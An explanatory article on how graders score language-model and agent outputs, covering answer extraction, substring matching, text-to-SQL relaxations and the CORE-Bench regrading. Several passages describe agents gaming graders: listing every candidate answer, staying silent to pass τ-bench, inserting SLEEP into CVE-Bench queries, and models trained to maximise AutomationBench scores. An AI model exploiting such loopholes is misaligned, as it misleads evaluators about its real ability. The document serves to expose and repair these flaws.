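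| Benchmark and model | Responses checked | Over-credited | Under-credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD, Pixtral-12B | 65 | 40 (62%) | 0 |
| MMAD, Llama-3.2-11B | 65 | 25 (38%) | 4 (6%) |
| PMC-VQA, Pixtral-12B | 48 | 5 (10%) | 2 (4%) |
| PMC-VQA, Llama-3.2-11B | 48 | 4 (8%) | 15 (31%) |

These samples are mostly responses on which the rules disagreed, so the percentages don't apply to the whole tests. The last row shows that a method can lower a model's score even when it reads an answer from every response. PMC-VQA's grader applies the spelling comparison to every response, including those with a clear letter. On 153 of 600 questions, it replaced a correct answer from Llama-3.2-11B with a different option. Overall, it scored the model 19 points lower than simply reading the letters would have.

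Marking unreadable answers wrong can also be inaccurate. In 17% of the 110 unreadable MMAD responses, the model gave the correct answer in words, such as "No.", which a grader that looks only for option letters would mark wrong.

Hasan and Lwowski found no robust change in rankings when they varied only the fallback. On one benchmark, a different model came first when unreadable answers counted as wrong, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. On MMAD, the two affected models gained almost the same amount, so Llama-3.2-11B led Pixtral-12B by about 8 points under both fallbacks. Stable rankings help somewhat in choosing between models, but they don't help an engineer who needs to know whether a model finds 52% or 74% of the right answers.

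Changing the main extraction rule changed the rankings. ScienceQA's grader accepts only "The answer is X.", while the models usually wrote "The answer is (X)." Accepting the brackets raised Llama-3.2-11B from 44.8% to 74.3% and from last place to fourth. In a separate test on MMAD, a reasoning model that always gave a readable answer scored 78.4% when the grader took the last letter it found and 68.9% when it took the first, because the model listed the options before choosing one. Some versions of MMAD's scoring code take the first letter and others the last.

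Another option is to leave unreadable answers out of the score. This matters little when there are few of them. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them, and a hand check of 500 responses found that its parser failed on only 1.3%. At that rate, excluding them can raise a score by at most 1.3 points, although a model that often ignores the format could gain more. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in a cybersecurity benchmark. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct, so the benchmark's own rule gives the model 100%, compared with 0.2% if all 1,000 answers are counted.

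### A data-analysis agent with human labels

GSM8K and the multiple-choice tests measure single replies. An agent's output also contains code, printed results and commentary, any of which may include numbers. Zheng and Hsu's study of LAMBDA shows how this affects grading, and it has a human label for every task.

LAMBDA uses one language model to write and run code and another to check for errors and request revisions. It worked on 153 questions about data files, each with a single number as the answer. Zheng and Hsu's software graded the results in several steps:

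1. It splits the output into blocks and scores each block by how many of the question's keywords it contains, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is".
2. It collects the numbers in the best block, leaving out line numbers and similar clutter.
3. If it finds no number, or more than three, it asks the agent to reply with a single number. It does this at most twice.
4. The strict grader applies its 2% test to the number closest to the key.
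5. If the strict grader fails the answer, a language model reads the full output, picks out the intended answer and compares it with the key, allowing a difference of 3%.

The lenient grader runs last. Unlike the strict grader, it must choose the agent's answer before it receives the answer key. An answer passes lenient grading if either grader accepts it.

A human annotator read the full record of every task and judged 72 answers correct and 81 wrong. In the table below, recall is the share of the 72 correct answers that a grader passed.

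| Grader | Correct answers passed | Recall | Wrong answers passed | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, using the last number | 19 | 26% | 0 | 12.4% |
| Strict, using the best block | 62 | 86% | 0 | 40.5% |
| Lenient | 70 | 97% | 0 | 45.8% |
| Human annotator | 72 | – | – | 47.1% |

The last-number rule gave the highest score on GSM8K but the lowest here, because it picks up numbers from LAMBDA's numbered suggestions. A rule that works for one system's writing style can fail completely on another's. Better parsing more than tripled the agent's score on the same outputs.

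Poor parsing also made the agent look inconsistent. Using the last-number rule, Zheng and Hsu found 46 tasks where the number in the agent's prose seemed to contradict the number its code had printed, but they found none with the better parser.

Even the better parser can miss an obvious answer. One question asked for the probability that a randomly chosen borrower had a mortgage or owned a home. The agent's code printed the correct value, 0.61, and the agent repeated it in its commentary. But the code also printed the first five rows of a table with 55 columns, which filled the output with irrelevant numbers. The parser skipped this output and selected the code, where it extracted the 2 from an instruction to round the result to 2 decimal places. The strict grader failed the answer, and the lenient grader found 0.61 in the full text.

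Zheng and Hsu ran the whole test twice. Each request for a single number repeated the original question in Mode A but not in Mode B.

| Run | Strict score | Lenient score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 40.5% | 45.8% | 8 tasks |
| Mode B | 43.1% | 46.4% | 5 tasks |

The paper's text reports a gap of only 0.7 points between strict and lenient scores under the last-number rule. This doesn't match its own results for Mode A, where the gap is 33 points (19 passes against 70).

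The two modes have similar averages but differ on individual tasks. The strict grader passed 47 tasks in both runs, 15 only in Mode A, and 19 only in Mode B. The question about borrowers was one of the 19. Changing the grader affected far fewer tasks than running the agent again, so an evaluator who compares graders on two separate runs could easily mistake variation in the agent for a difference between the graders.

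For the same reason, the requests for a single number don't count as re-scoring. They helped a great deal, since the lenient grader's recall was only 35% without them. But in 78 of the 94 tasks where a request produced a gradable answer, the lenient grader had found no match in the earlier output, so the agent had to write something new.

The lenient grader passed none of the 81 wrong answers, which is reassuring for a grader built to rescue failures. With a sample this size, though, the true rate of false accepts could still be as high as about 4%. The only annotator could see the automated grades during part of the review and used the same 3% tolerance as the lenient grader. If that tolerance is too generous, both make the same mistake. For example, the study treats 0.870 as matching a key of 0.865, which is probably harmless but might not be on a question that tests precision. The agent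 and the lenient grader also used models from the same company, so they may make some of the same errors.

These results apply to single-number answers, where a person can usually see at once what the agent meant. They don't show that a lenient grader would be equally safe if it could also change signs or units, or accept the right number anywhere in the output.

### What re-scoring can establish

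Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new rule to saved outputs, from re-generation, which produces new outputs. In re-scoring, the whole difference between two scores comes from the grader, so no statistical test is needed to separate it from random variation in the model. Re-scoring also usually takes little compute. It can check claims that training has improved a model, since the model may have learned the format the grader rewards.

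In Berriche and colleagues' audit of ten models, the choice of extraction rule typically moved an affected model's score by only 1.3 points. But one model scored 0.3% when its output had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the right answer. The typical change is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model has a problem.

Re-scoring can also help explain why two benchmarks rank the same submissions differently. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test how well coding agents speed up programs, and eight submissions appear on both. The official rankings disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) applied each benchmark's scoring rule to the saved results of the other. The disagreements fell to 6 pairs when both used GSO's rule and rose to 11 when both used SWE-fficiency's.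 The scoring rule affects the rankings, but so do the tasks, because disagreements remained under both rules.

The size of the difference between rules' scores depends on which rules someone chose to try, so it doesn't measure error. In the GSM8K experiment, the scores span almost 36 points, but without the phrase rule they would span only 2.5. The true score may also fall outside the range of results, because every rule may miss the same correct answers or accept the same wrong ones.

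Adding a more lenient second grader can make scores especially hard to interpret. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A string-matching program scored the answers, and then a small language model judged most of them again. Accepting an answer if either grader passed it raised every model's score and shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 14.5 points to 3.9. The judge reviewed 99 of the last-place model's rejected answers and accepted 93, which moved that model into a tie for first.

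That would happen if the string-matching program had rejected many correct answers, but also if the judge had accepted many wrong ones, since false accepts help the models with the most failures. The same model came seventh when scored by the judge's verdict alone, because the judge also rejected some answers that the program had passed. Pall doesn't treat either grader as ground truth. The judge agreed with another language model on only 698 of the 874 answers that both reviewed.

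Comparing a grader's results with human labels shows whether it is too harsh or too lenient. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern-based grading with labels for 36 models on 15 tests. A language model produced the labels, which agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments. The pattern-based grader was usually too harsh. On open-ended mathematics, it scored each of 13 models from three families 5 to 30 points too low.

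The labels also show where the grading failed. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on open-ended mathematics, 29.0 of them because the grader couldn't find an answer, so a better extraction rule would help it. Such a rule would do almost nothing for Qwen3-32B, which lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice tests, because there the grader nearly always found the answer but then failed to match it to the key. Qwen dropped about 18 places in the ranking as a result of these matching failures.

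Human labels are most useful when the labeller doesn't know the answer key. Hasan and Lwowski's readers had to decide what a response meant before they could know whether it would pass. Zheng and Hsu's annotator compared each answer with the key, which matters little when the agent has clearly printed one number but would matter much more if the output could reasonably mean two things and only one was correct.

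## Graders that accept any output containing the right answer

Containment grading, which programmers call substring matching, passes an output if the answer key appears anywhere in it, without first extracting a single answer. This prevents many false rejects because the answer can be in any sentence. But an agent that mentions ten candidates gets ten chances to match, and the grader in effect picks the best one. This means the agent now sets K in the formula for chance passes.

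Suppose a shop asks how many of its orders are late, and the key is "4".

| Output | Contains "4"? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 orders are late. | Yes | Yes |
| There are 7 late orders, not 4. | Yes | No |
| Only order 1402 is late. | Yes | No |
| It could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. | Yes | No |
| Four orders are late. | No | Yes |

The last output fails because containment grading still depends on notation. The same rule can be too loose and too strict on one question.

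Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for problems like these in benchmarks that major AI developers use. They reviewed 17 benchmarks, drew up an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten of them, finding that seven had flaws in how they determined whether an agent had succeeded. For substring matching, they recommend that graders handle negation, that agents not be able to pass by listing every possible answer, and that the answer key be complex enough to make guessing it unlikely.

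### Saying everything or nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. The agent talks to a user, looks up records and changes them if the company's policy allows it. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. On some tasks it also checks that the agent's messages contain certain text.

The agent should refuse some requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the database should then stay unchanged. If such a task also doesn't require any specific text in the reply, an agent that never replies will pass. Zhu and colleagues measured this with two trivial agents, one that returned immediately and one that output all the data.

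| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

According to the paper's summary, listing every answer inflates measured performance by 40%, but most of that comes from tasks the silent agent also passes. Listing adds 2 points to the silent agent's score on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks. On those extra tasks, the required text was copied from the database or was as short as "4", so a dump of all the data was bound to contain it.

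The silent agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agent may have read the policy and refused correctly on many of the same tasks, but the grader doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from silence. Its score therefore doesn't show how much of the 35% came from correct refusals, and subtracting the silent agent's 38 points wouldn't correct it.

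Running the test several times doesn't help. The trivial agents pass the same tasks every time, so they score the same whether the benchmark requires one success in several attempts or success in all of them.

### WebArena and CVE-Bench

WebArena tests agents on copies of real websites, using string matching to score some answers and a language model to judge others. The audit is usually quoted as finding that WebArena overestimates performance by 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to string matching in their introduction, but their results give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attribute it to string matching and the judge together. They don't show the calculation or say whether the figure is in percentage points or relative to the agents' scores. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than the τ-bench figures, which anyone can reproduce with an agent that does nothing.

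WebArena's substring matching checks only whether the output contains the right answer, so an agent can pass by listing the contents of a page. On tasks where the right answer is "N/A", the judge accepts an empty reply.

The judge also makes mistakes. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, for a total of 53, and the judge passed it. A search for "63" would have rejected this answer.

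The paper details one repair, to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker tells the database to pause if a certain condition is true, then uses the delays to work out the database's contents. The grader checked whether the database's log contained the pause command, SLEEP. This was containment grading applied to a log instead of an answer, so agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. The flaw inflated scores by 32.5 points. Zhu and colleagues corrected the check, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

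### Relaxed comparisons of database results

Agents that query databases return tables, which a grader can compare much more precisely than text. In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a system receives a question in English and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. Each question has a "gold" query written by a person. The usual grader runs both queries on the same database and passes the system's query if the results match. This measure is called execution accuracy.

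Two people could easily answer the same question with slightly different tables, so graders relax the comparison. In *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) go through the common relaxations and point out that each can cause false accepts when graders apply it and false rejects when they don't. In each invented example below, a relaxed grader accepts a wrong answer.

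The first relaxation ignores the order of the rows. This is usually sensible, because SQL doesn't guarantee any order unless the query asks for one. But suppose the question is "List the sales staff from highest to lowest sales":

| Row | Answer key | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, 90 | Cem, 40 |
| 2 | Ben, 70 | Ben, 70 |
| 3 | Cem, 40 | Ana, 90 |

Renggli and colleagues found 24 questions, about 1%, in the test set of Spider, a widely used benchmark, where the gold query sorts its full result and a result in the wrong order would pass under this relaxation.

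Many graders also ignore duplicate rows. If the question is "How much did each customer pay today?", two customers who paid the same amount become one:

| Row | Answer key | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 35 | – |

Anyone who adds up the agent's figures gets 55 instead of 75. But without this relaxation, systems would often have to guess whether to remove duplicates. In Spider, 151 gold queries explicitly remove duplicates from their final result, but very few of the corresponding questions ask for unique values.

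Column order is a convention much like axis order in a grid. A grader that tries every order will accept the right names under the wrong headings. Here the task is to give the sender and recipient of each transfer:

| Transfer | Key: sender | Key: recipient | Agent: sender | Agent: recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ana |
| 2 | Cem | Dora | Dora | Cem |

To avoid this, Spider's grader parses the query to find which database column each output column came from. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that this method fails on many complex queries.

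Trying every column order is slow for wide tables. A quicker method ignores the columns altogether and compares all the values as one list or set. The grader then no longer checks which values belong together. Suppose the question is "Who is each employee's manager?":

| Row | Key: employee | Key: manager | Agent: employee | Agent: manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben | Ana | Dora |
| 2 | Cem | Dora | Cem | Ben |

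Both tables contain the same four names, so the agent passes even though every manager is wrong. The answer would still be wrong if the columns were reordered.

Renggli and colleagues say that BIRD, another major benchmark, compares values in this way. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead defines BIRD's rule as requiring the same set of rows, which would reject the table above. Renggli and colleagues also complain that benchmarks often don't state their relaxations clearly, so people have to work them out from the code.

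The last relaxation accepts extra columns, and it is the closest to containment grading. Spider has a question about which state has the most students, and its gold query returns only the state. Adding the number of students would do no harm. But an agent can also add a competing answer. Suppose the question is "What does each product cost with tax?":

| Product | Key: price | Agent: first price | Agent: second price |
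|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Desk | 120 | 100 | 120 |

The agent has given the price both with and without tax but hasn't said which is which. It could even return every column it can find. If it picks the right rows and the answer needs no calculation, the result will include the right column.

Graders may also ignore data types, so that text matches a number. This helps when a database stores its numbers as text, but it can make the postcode 02139 match 2139.

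Empty results cause the same problem as silence on τ-bench. If the gold query returns nothing, any other query that returns nothing will match it. Renggli and colleagues found 25 such questions, about 1% of Spider's test set, and 21 of their gold queries were wrong. A system could therefore pass by returning no rows when the correct answer has some.

### Several accepted results

Most of these false accepts happen because the grader applies the same relaxation to every question. Row order matters for a ranking but not for an unordered list, so it makes more sense to choose the relaxations for each question separately.

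*Spider 2.0* takes this approach to columns. It has 632 tasks based on real business databases, and its agents explore the data, read documentation and run queries before they answer. Some questions don't say which columns to return, so Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote evaluation scripts that check only the essential columns for each task. They tested the scripts on false results, which should fail, and correctly formatted ones, which should pass. This is a useful check on any lenient grader, but it only covers the mistakes its designers think of. For example, the table with two prices could still pass if the script ignores the extra column.

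*Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, an extension of the benchmark, has settings for each task that specify whether row order matters and which columns to check. One task lists seven columns and skips the fourth. Readers can therefore see what the grader ignores without reading its code.

Even a careful grader can contain bugs. According to the news section of its *Spider 2.0* site, XLANG Lab fixed the evaluation software on 29 October 2024 and then refreshed the affected leaderboard scores.

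Ignoring columns doesn't help when two different sets of rows are both reasonable. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a BIRD question that asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie for smallest, one query returns all of them and another returns just one. The wording suggests a single country but doesn't specify how to break a tie. About 15% of Spider's test questions have gold queries that sort the results and keep only the first few, so they could have the same problem.

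The toolkit by Hassanzadeh and colleagues lets a benchmark store several gold queries for one question. It scores the system's query against each and reports the maximum, which is a favourable-reading score. This is safer than a general relaxation because someone has to write each accepted answer in advance and can leave out the unreasonable ones. Renggli and colleagues also favour listing the valid queries, but warn that a question can have so many that listing them all takes a great deal of work.

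The toolkit also reports a strict match, a match that allows missing or extra columns, and BIRD's own rule side by side, so a user can see how much of a score depends on relaxing the match. It can also use a language model as a judge, but to save money it skips the judge when the match on a subset of columns has already succeeded. The judge can therefore accept a query that the match rejected, but it never examines one that passed only because of an extra column.

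### Examinations or patients

A query can also pass a strict comparison by luck, especially when the answer is one small number. BIRD has a question about how many male patients were tested between 1995 and 1997, were later diagnosed with Behçet's disease, and did not stay in hospital. The gold query counts examinations, so a patient with two examinations counts twice, while one system's query counts each patient once.

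Suppose the database contains two such patients:

| Patient | Matching examinations |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 1 |

The gold query returns 3 and the generated query returns 2. But on BIRD's own test database, both return 2, so the generated query passes.

Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both queries reasonable. A hospital might count examinations to measure its workload, or patients to learn how many people had the disease. The words "how many male patients" seem to fit the second reading better, which would make the gold query the worse of the two. A stricter grader would still fail the generated query because its result differs from the gold query's.

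They found this case with SpotIt, a tool that searches for a database on which two queries give different results. It turns the queries into logical formulas and uses an automated solver to search databases with at most five rows in each table. It then runs both queries on the database it finds to confirm the difference.

SpotIt tested ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions, using each database it found to test the other systems as well. Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points. The leading system dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% because 207 of its passing queries were not equivalent to the gold queries, and it fell to fourth place.

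Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the 207 by hand and judged 26% to be real errors by the system. Another 10% came from ambiguous questions, and most of the rest from faulty gold queries. If the sample is representative, real errors account for about 3.5 of the 13.5 points that the leading system lost. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the original test but disagreed with the gold query under SpotIt. The gold query was at fault in 31 of these cases, and the systems were wrong in two.

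Klopfenstein and colleagues also tried SpotIt on 135 Spider 2.0 questions. GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%, and that of OmniSQL, a specialised system, fell from 34.1% to 22.2%. SpotIt could analyse only 51% of GPT-5's passing queries and 61% of OmniSQL's. The rest still counted as passes, so a complete search might have found more differences.

### Judging what the question meant

If gold queries are often wrong or reflect only one reading, a grader could instead judge whether the system's query answers the question. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this with two language-model judges, the Prover and the Refuter.

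1. A query that doesn't run fails.
2. If its result differs from the gold result, the Prover decides whether it answers the question. The Prover sees the question, the database and the system's query and result, but not the gold query. If it says no, the query fails.
3. If the Prover says yes, the Refuter compares the query with the gold query and tries to find a reason to overturn the decision. It can also conclude that the gold query is wrong, or that the question is ambiguous and both queries are acceptable.
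4. If the two results match in the first place, the Prover isn't needed, and the Refuter checks whether the match was a coincidence.

Like Hasan and Lwowski's human readers, the Prover can't choose a reading just because it matches the key. The Refuter then uses the gold query as evidence without assuming it is right.

Pei and colleagues tested ROSE on 585 expert-labelled queries. Their main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

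| Grader | Kappa | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 0.26 | 55.9% |
| Best earlier language-model grader, using o3 | 0.57 | 79.0% |
| Prover alone, using o3 | 0.61 | 85.5% |
| ROSE, using o3 | 0.80 | 91.8% |
| ROSE, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 86.8% |
| ROSE, using DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 84.6% |

The Prover alone agrees with the experts more often than the best earlier grader, even though it isn't given the gold query. Adding the Refuter raises kappa by 0.2 with o3.

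These results probably overstate how well ROSE handles ambiguity. Two experts judged each query, and Pei and colleagues kept only those on which both experts agreed, which they acknowledge excluded many of the hardest cases. ROSE's accuracy also depends heavily on the model used as judge. With o3, it labeled 57 questions ambiguous, and 91% of those labels were correct. With DeepSeek-R1, it labeled 108 questions ambiguous, and only 52% were correct. Since an ambiguous label can let both queries pass, a weaker judge could make ROSE too lenient.

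The system whose score fell from 71.3% to 57.8% under SpotIt rises from 71.5% to 78.3% under ROSE, on a 500-question subset of BIRD. SpotIt fails a query if its result differs from the gold query's on any database SpotIt can construct, while ROSE can pass a query that disagrees with the gold query. Given how many faulty gold queries Klopfenstein and colleagues found, ROSE's score is probably closer to the system's real ability, although ROSE may pass some queries that are wrong.

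The ranking also changes. GPT-5 scores well below that system on execution accuracy, at 55.7%, but well above it under ROSE, at 88.9%. Pei and colleagues suggest that systems trained on BIRD's data have learned its conventions, while general models write valid queries in other styles. However, GPT-5 and o3, the judge in this comparison, are both OpenAI models and may interpret some questions the same way. A human check of the queries that only ROSE accepted would help show how much of GPT-5's gain is real.

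### Failing an agent for what it adds

Containment grading only checks whether the output contains the right answer. A negative assertion is a check that fails the agent if the output contains something it must not.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) uses negative assertions to grade office work. The benchmark, developed at the software company Zapier, gives agents tasks across 47 simulated business applications, such as email, calendars and customer records. The grader inspects the applications afterwards and ignores how the agent did the work. If the task was to email one customer, an ordinary assertion checks that the message is in the sent folder. An agent could satisfy it by emailing everyone in the company. A negative assertion fails the agent for sending the other messages, and the benchmark gives no partial credit.

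An agent that emails everyone uses the same strategy as one that lists every possible answer, but with worse consequences for the user. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the system that should stay unchanged. τ-bench does this by comparing the whole database, so an agent that makes an unauthorised change fails. WebArena checks only the parts relevant to the task, so it can miss other damage.

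Negative assertions can't catch an agent that does nothing, since it adds nothing wrong, so AutomationBench also requires every task to change at least one record. If the task calls for a judgment, such as how urgent a request is, the agent has to record its decision in the application, for example by setting a status or score. A status field holds only one value, so the agent can't enter a list of candidates. τ-bench could do the same for its impossible requests by requiring the agent to record a refusal and the reason for it.

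Free text is harder to check this way. In the late-orders example, a grader could fail any output that contains a number other than 4. That would catch the agent that listed 1 to 6, but it would also fail "4 of the 12 orders are late", which is correct. Asking for the answer in a separate field avoids the problem and still lets the agent explain its answer elsewhere.

Claude Opus 4.7, the best model on AutomationBench in April 2026, passed 9.9% of the tasks. Models often failed to find the data they needed or stopped before they had processed every item on a list, so the low pass rate doesn't show how often negative assertions changed a result.

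Designers also have to anticipate what an agent might do wrong. To find gaps, Shepard and Salimans trained models to maximise the benchmark's score. This exposed some common ways of gaming the grader, and they then tightened the checks.

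## CORE-Bench: re-reading an agent's failures

When a grader rejects too many correct answers, people can read the rejected answers and overrule the grader. CORE-Bench's developers did this in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95% with no new output from the model.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' own code and data. It draws on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and keeps 45 of them for testing. At the Hard level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the software the code needs, work out what to run, and find the results in the output. The answers it has to report include a neural network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training and the label of the green line in a figure.

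Each paper has between one and eight questions, and the agent passes only if it gets all of them right. At least one question per paper is hard to guess, usually because the answer is an open-ended number. The all-or-nothing rule protects against lucky passes, but it also magnifies the effect of wrongly rejected answers. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers, an agent that answered every question correctly would still fail about 15% of the tasks with eight questions.

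### An interval with no width

Some programs give slightly different results each time they run, so the grader needs some tolerance. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a new run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/3)

For three observations, t is about 4.30 in a standard statistical table, so the margin is almost five standard deviations. If the three runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the grader accepts anything from 0.77 to 0.87.

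Highly variable results would make the interval useless. Siegel and colleagues rejected one paper whose code gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. An interval from those two runs would include every possible probability.

The benchmark has the opposite problem. If all three runs give the same number, s is zero, the margin is zero, and the grader accepts only that number. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so this is the usual case. Computers store most decimals approximately, so the same calculation can differ in the last digit on another machine, and the grader would fail a correct answer. Rounding causes the same problem. One figure shows a score unrounded in its title and to three decimals in its legend, so an agent could correctly report either 0.4929241 or 0.493.

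Three runs with the same result also don't prove that the result never changes. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, describe a task that several agents failed without any apparent mistake. The three original runs had agreed, but when the team ran the code twice more, the answer changed. If a program gives its usual answer four times out of five, three runs will all give that answer about half the time. On another task, the answer depends on whether the agent uses a recent version of Python or the version used for the paper being reproduced.

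### From 42% to 95%

In 2024, the best agent passed 21% of the Hard tasks. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 42% using CORE-Agent, the benchmark developers' harness. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, and it passed 78%. Carlini also reported several grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes how the benchmark's developers spent three days checking the results. They accepted the model's answers on eight disputed tasks and removed a ninth.

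| Harness and grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, after human review | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

About two thirds of the 53-point rise came from changing the harness, and the rest from changing the grading and the set of tasks. The developers didn't publish a regraded score for the CORE-Agent run, so comparing 42% with 95% mixes the two effects.

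The effect of the harness varies by model. Under automatic grading, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code also raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4's from 33% to 47%, but it lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

Faulty tasks may also have contributed to the 36-point gap between the two harnesses. On the corrected version of the benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks. This comparison is also imperfect, because a quarter of the tasks were new and CORE-Agent had a time limit of five hours, compared with 45 minutes for Claude Code.

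The published counts don't quite add up. With 35 passes out of 45, the model had ten failures. If eight of these became passes and the developers removed another, one failure should remain, for a score of 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. But Kapoor reports two remaining failures, which matches the 95.5% on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. Two explanations fit:

- The removed task was originally a pass, so the total is 35 − 1 + 8 = 42.
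- The grader had already passed one of the eight disputed tasks, so the total is 35 + 7 = 42.

The first explanation would mean the review also removed a false accept. The task required a dataset from a web address that no longer worked, so an agent that passed it couldn't have reproduced the result as intended. Kapoor doesn't list the affected tasks, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right.

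### Questions with several valid answers

Kapoor attributes the false rejects to the zero-width intervals and to underspecified tasks, where the grader had failed valid interpretations. Opus 4.5 also often solved a task by a correct method that the designers hadn't expected. The announcement gives no examples, but Nadgir and colleagues later listed the questions for which the corrected benchmark accepts more than one answer. Five are in the main set of tasks:

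| What the question asks for | Why there are several answers | What the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the line with the highest activation | Two plots show it in different colours | Either colour |
| p-value for a comparison of two groups | The results contain three p-values | Any of the three |
| Cell types with the highest correlation | The plots allow two possible answers | Cell types from either, in any order |
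| Group with the highest median score | The figure's label differs from the group's real name | Either name |
| A score from a figure | The title is unrounded and the legend is rounded | Either number |

The accepted answers for the group name and the score in the figure differ only in notation and rounding, so accepting both forms carries little risk. The questions about the colour, the p-value and the cell types are ambiguous. Accepting any of three p-values is fair to an agent that had no way to choose between them, but it also passes an agent that copied the first one it saw. Lines are usually drawn in one of a few common colours, so accepting two of them roughly doubles the chance of a lucky guess. If there are other questions about the same paper, the agent has to get those right too, which makes an undeserved pass less likely.

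### Why re-reading only failures raises the score

Accepting valid answers that a grader had failed makes the score more accurate only if the grader didn't also pass wrong answers. In an example with invented error rates, an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Reviewers who make no mistakes then re-read some or all of the answers.

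| Grading | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 63 | 6 | 69% |
| Failures re-read | 70 | 6 | 76% |
| Failures and passes re-read | 70 | 0 | 70% |

The automatic score is only one point too low because its false rejects and false accepts nearly cancel out. Re-reading only the failures corrects the false rejects but leaves the false accepts, so the score can only rise, and here it ends up six points too high. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they accepted two of the 24 wrong answers that the grader had correctly rejected, the score would reach 78%.

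The same problem affects comparisons between agents. If two agents each solve 70 tasks and people re-read the failures of only one, that agent's score ends up seven points higher.

In December 2025, the developers reviewed the disputed failures of one run. Kapoor stresses checking the "last mile" of unsolved tasks by hand and doesn't mention any review of the 35 passes. Of the 49 entries on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a manually validated score. The leaderboard's separate page for *Claude Code* shows automatic scores for all four models that Carlini ran.

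Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code is second at 62%. It trails Opus 4.5 by 16 points on automatic scores, but by 33 if readers compare its automatic score with Opus 4.5's manually validated one. The grader may have rejected some of Sonnet 4.5's valid answers too. If Sonnet 4.5 had failed all eight disputed tasks for the same reasons as Opus 4.5, correcting those grades would raise its score to about 82%.

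### Do grading faults appear only with capable agents?

Kapoor argues that the developers couldn't easily have found many of these errors earlier. When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20% and often got stuck installing software, so they rarely produced the unexpected but valid answers that exposed the grader's faults.

The invented error rates above show why this is plausible. An agent that solves 20 of 100 tasks would have 66 recorded failures, only two of them caused by the grader. An agent that solves 95 would have 13 or 14, and the grader would have caused nine or ten of them. Reading a strong agent's failures is therefore a good way to find false rejects.

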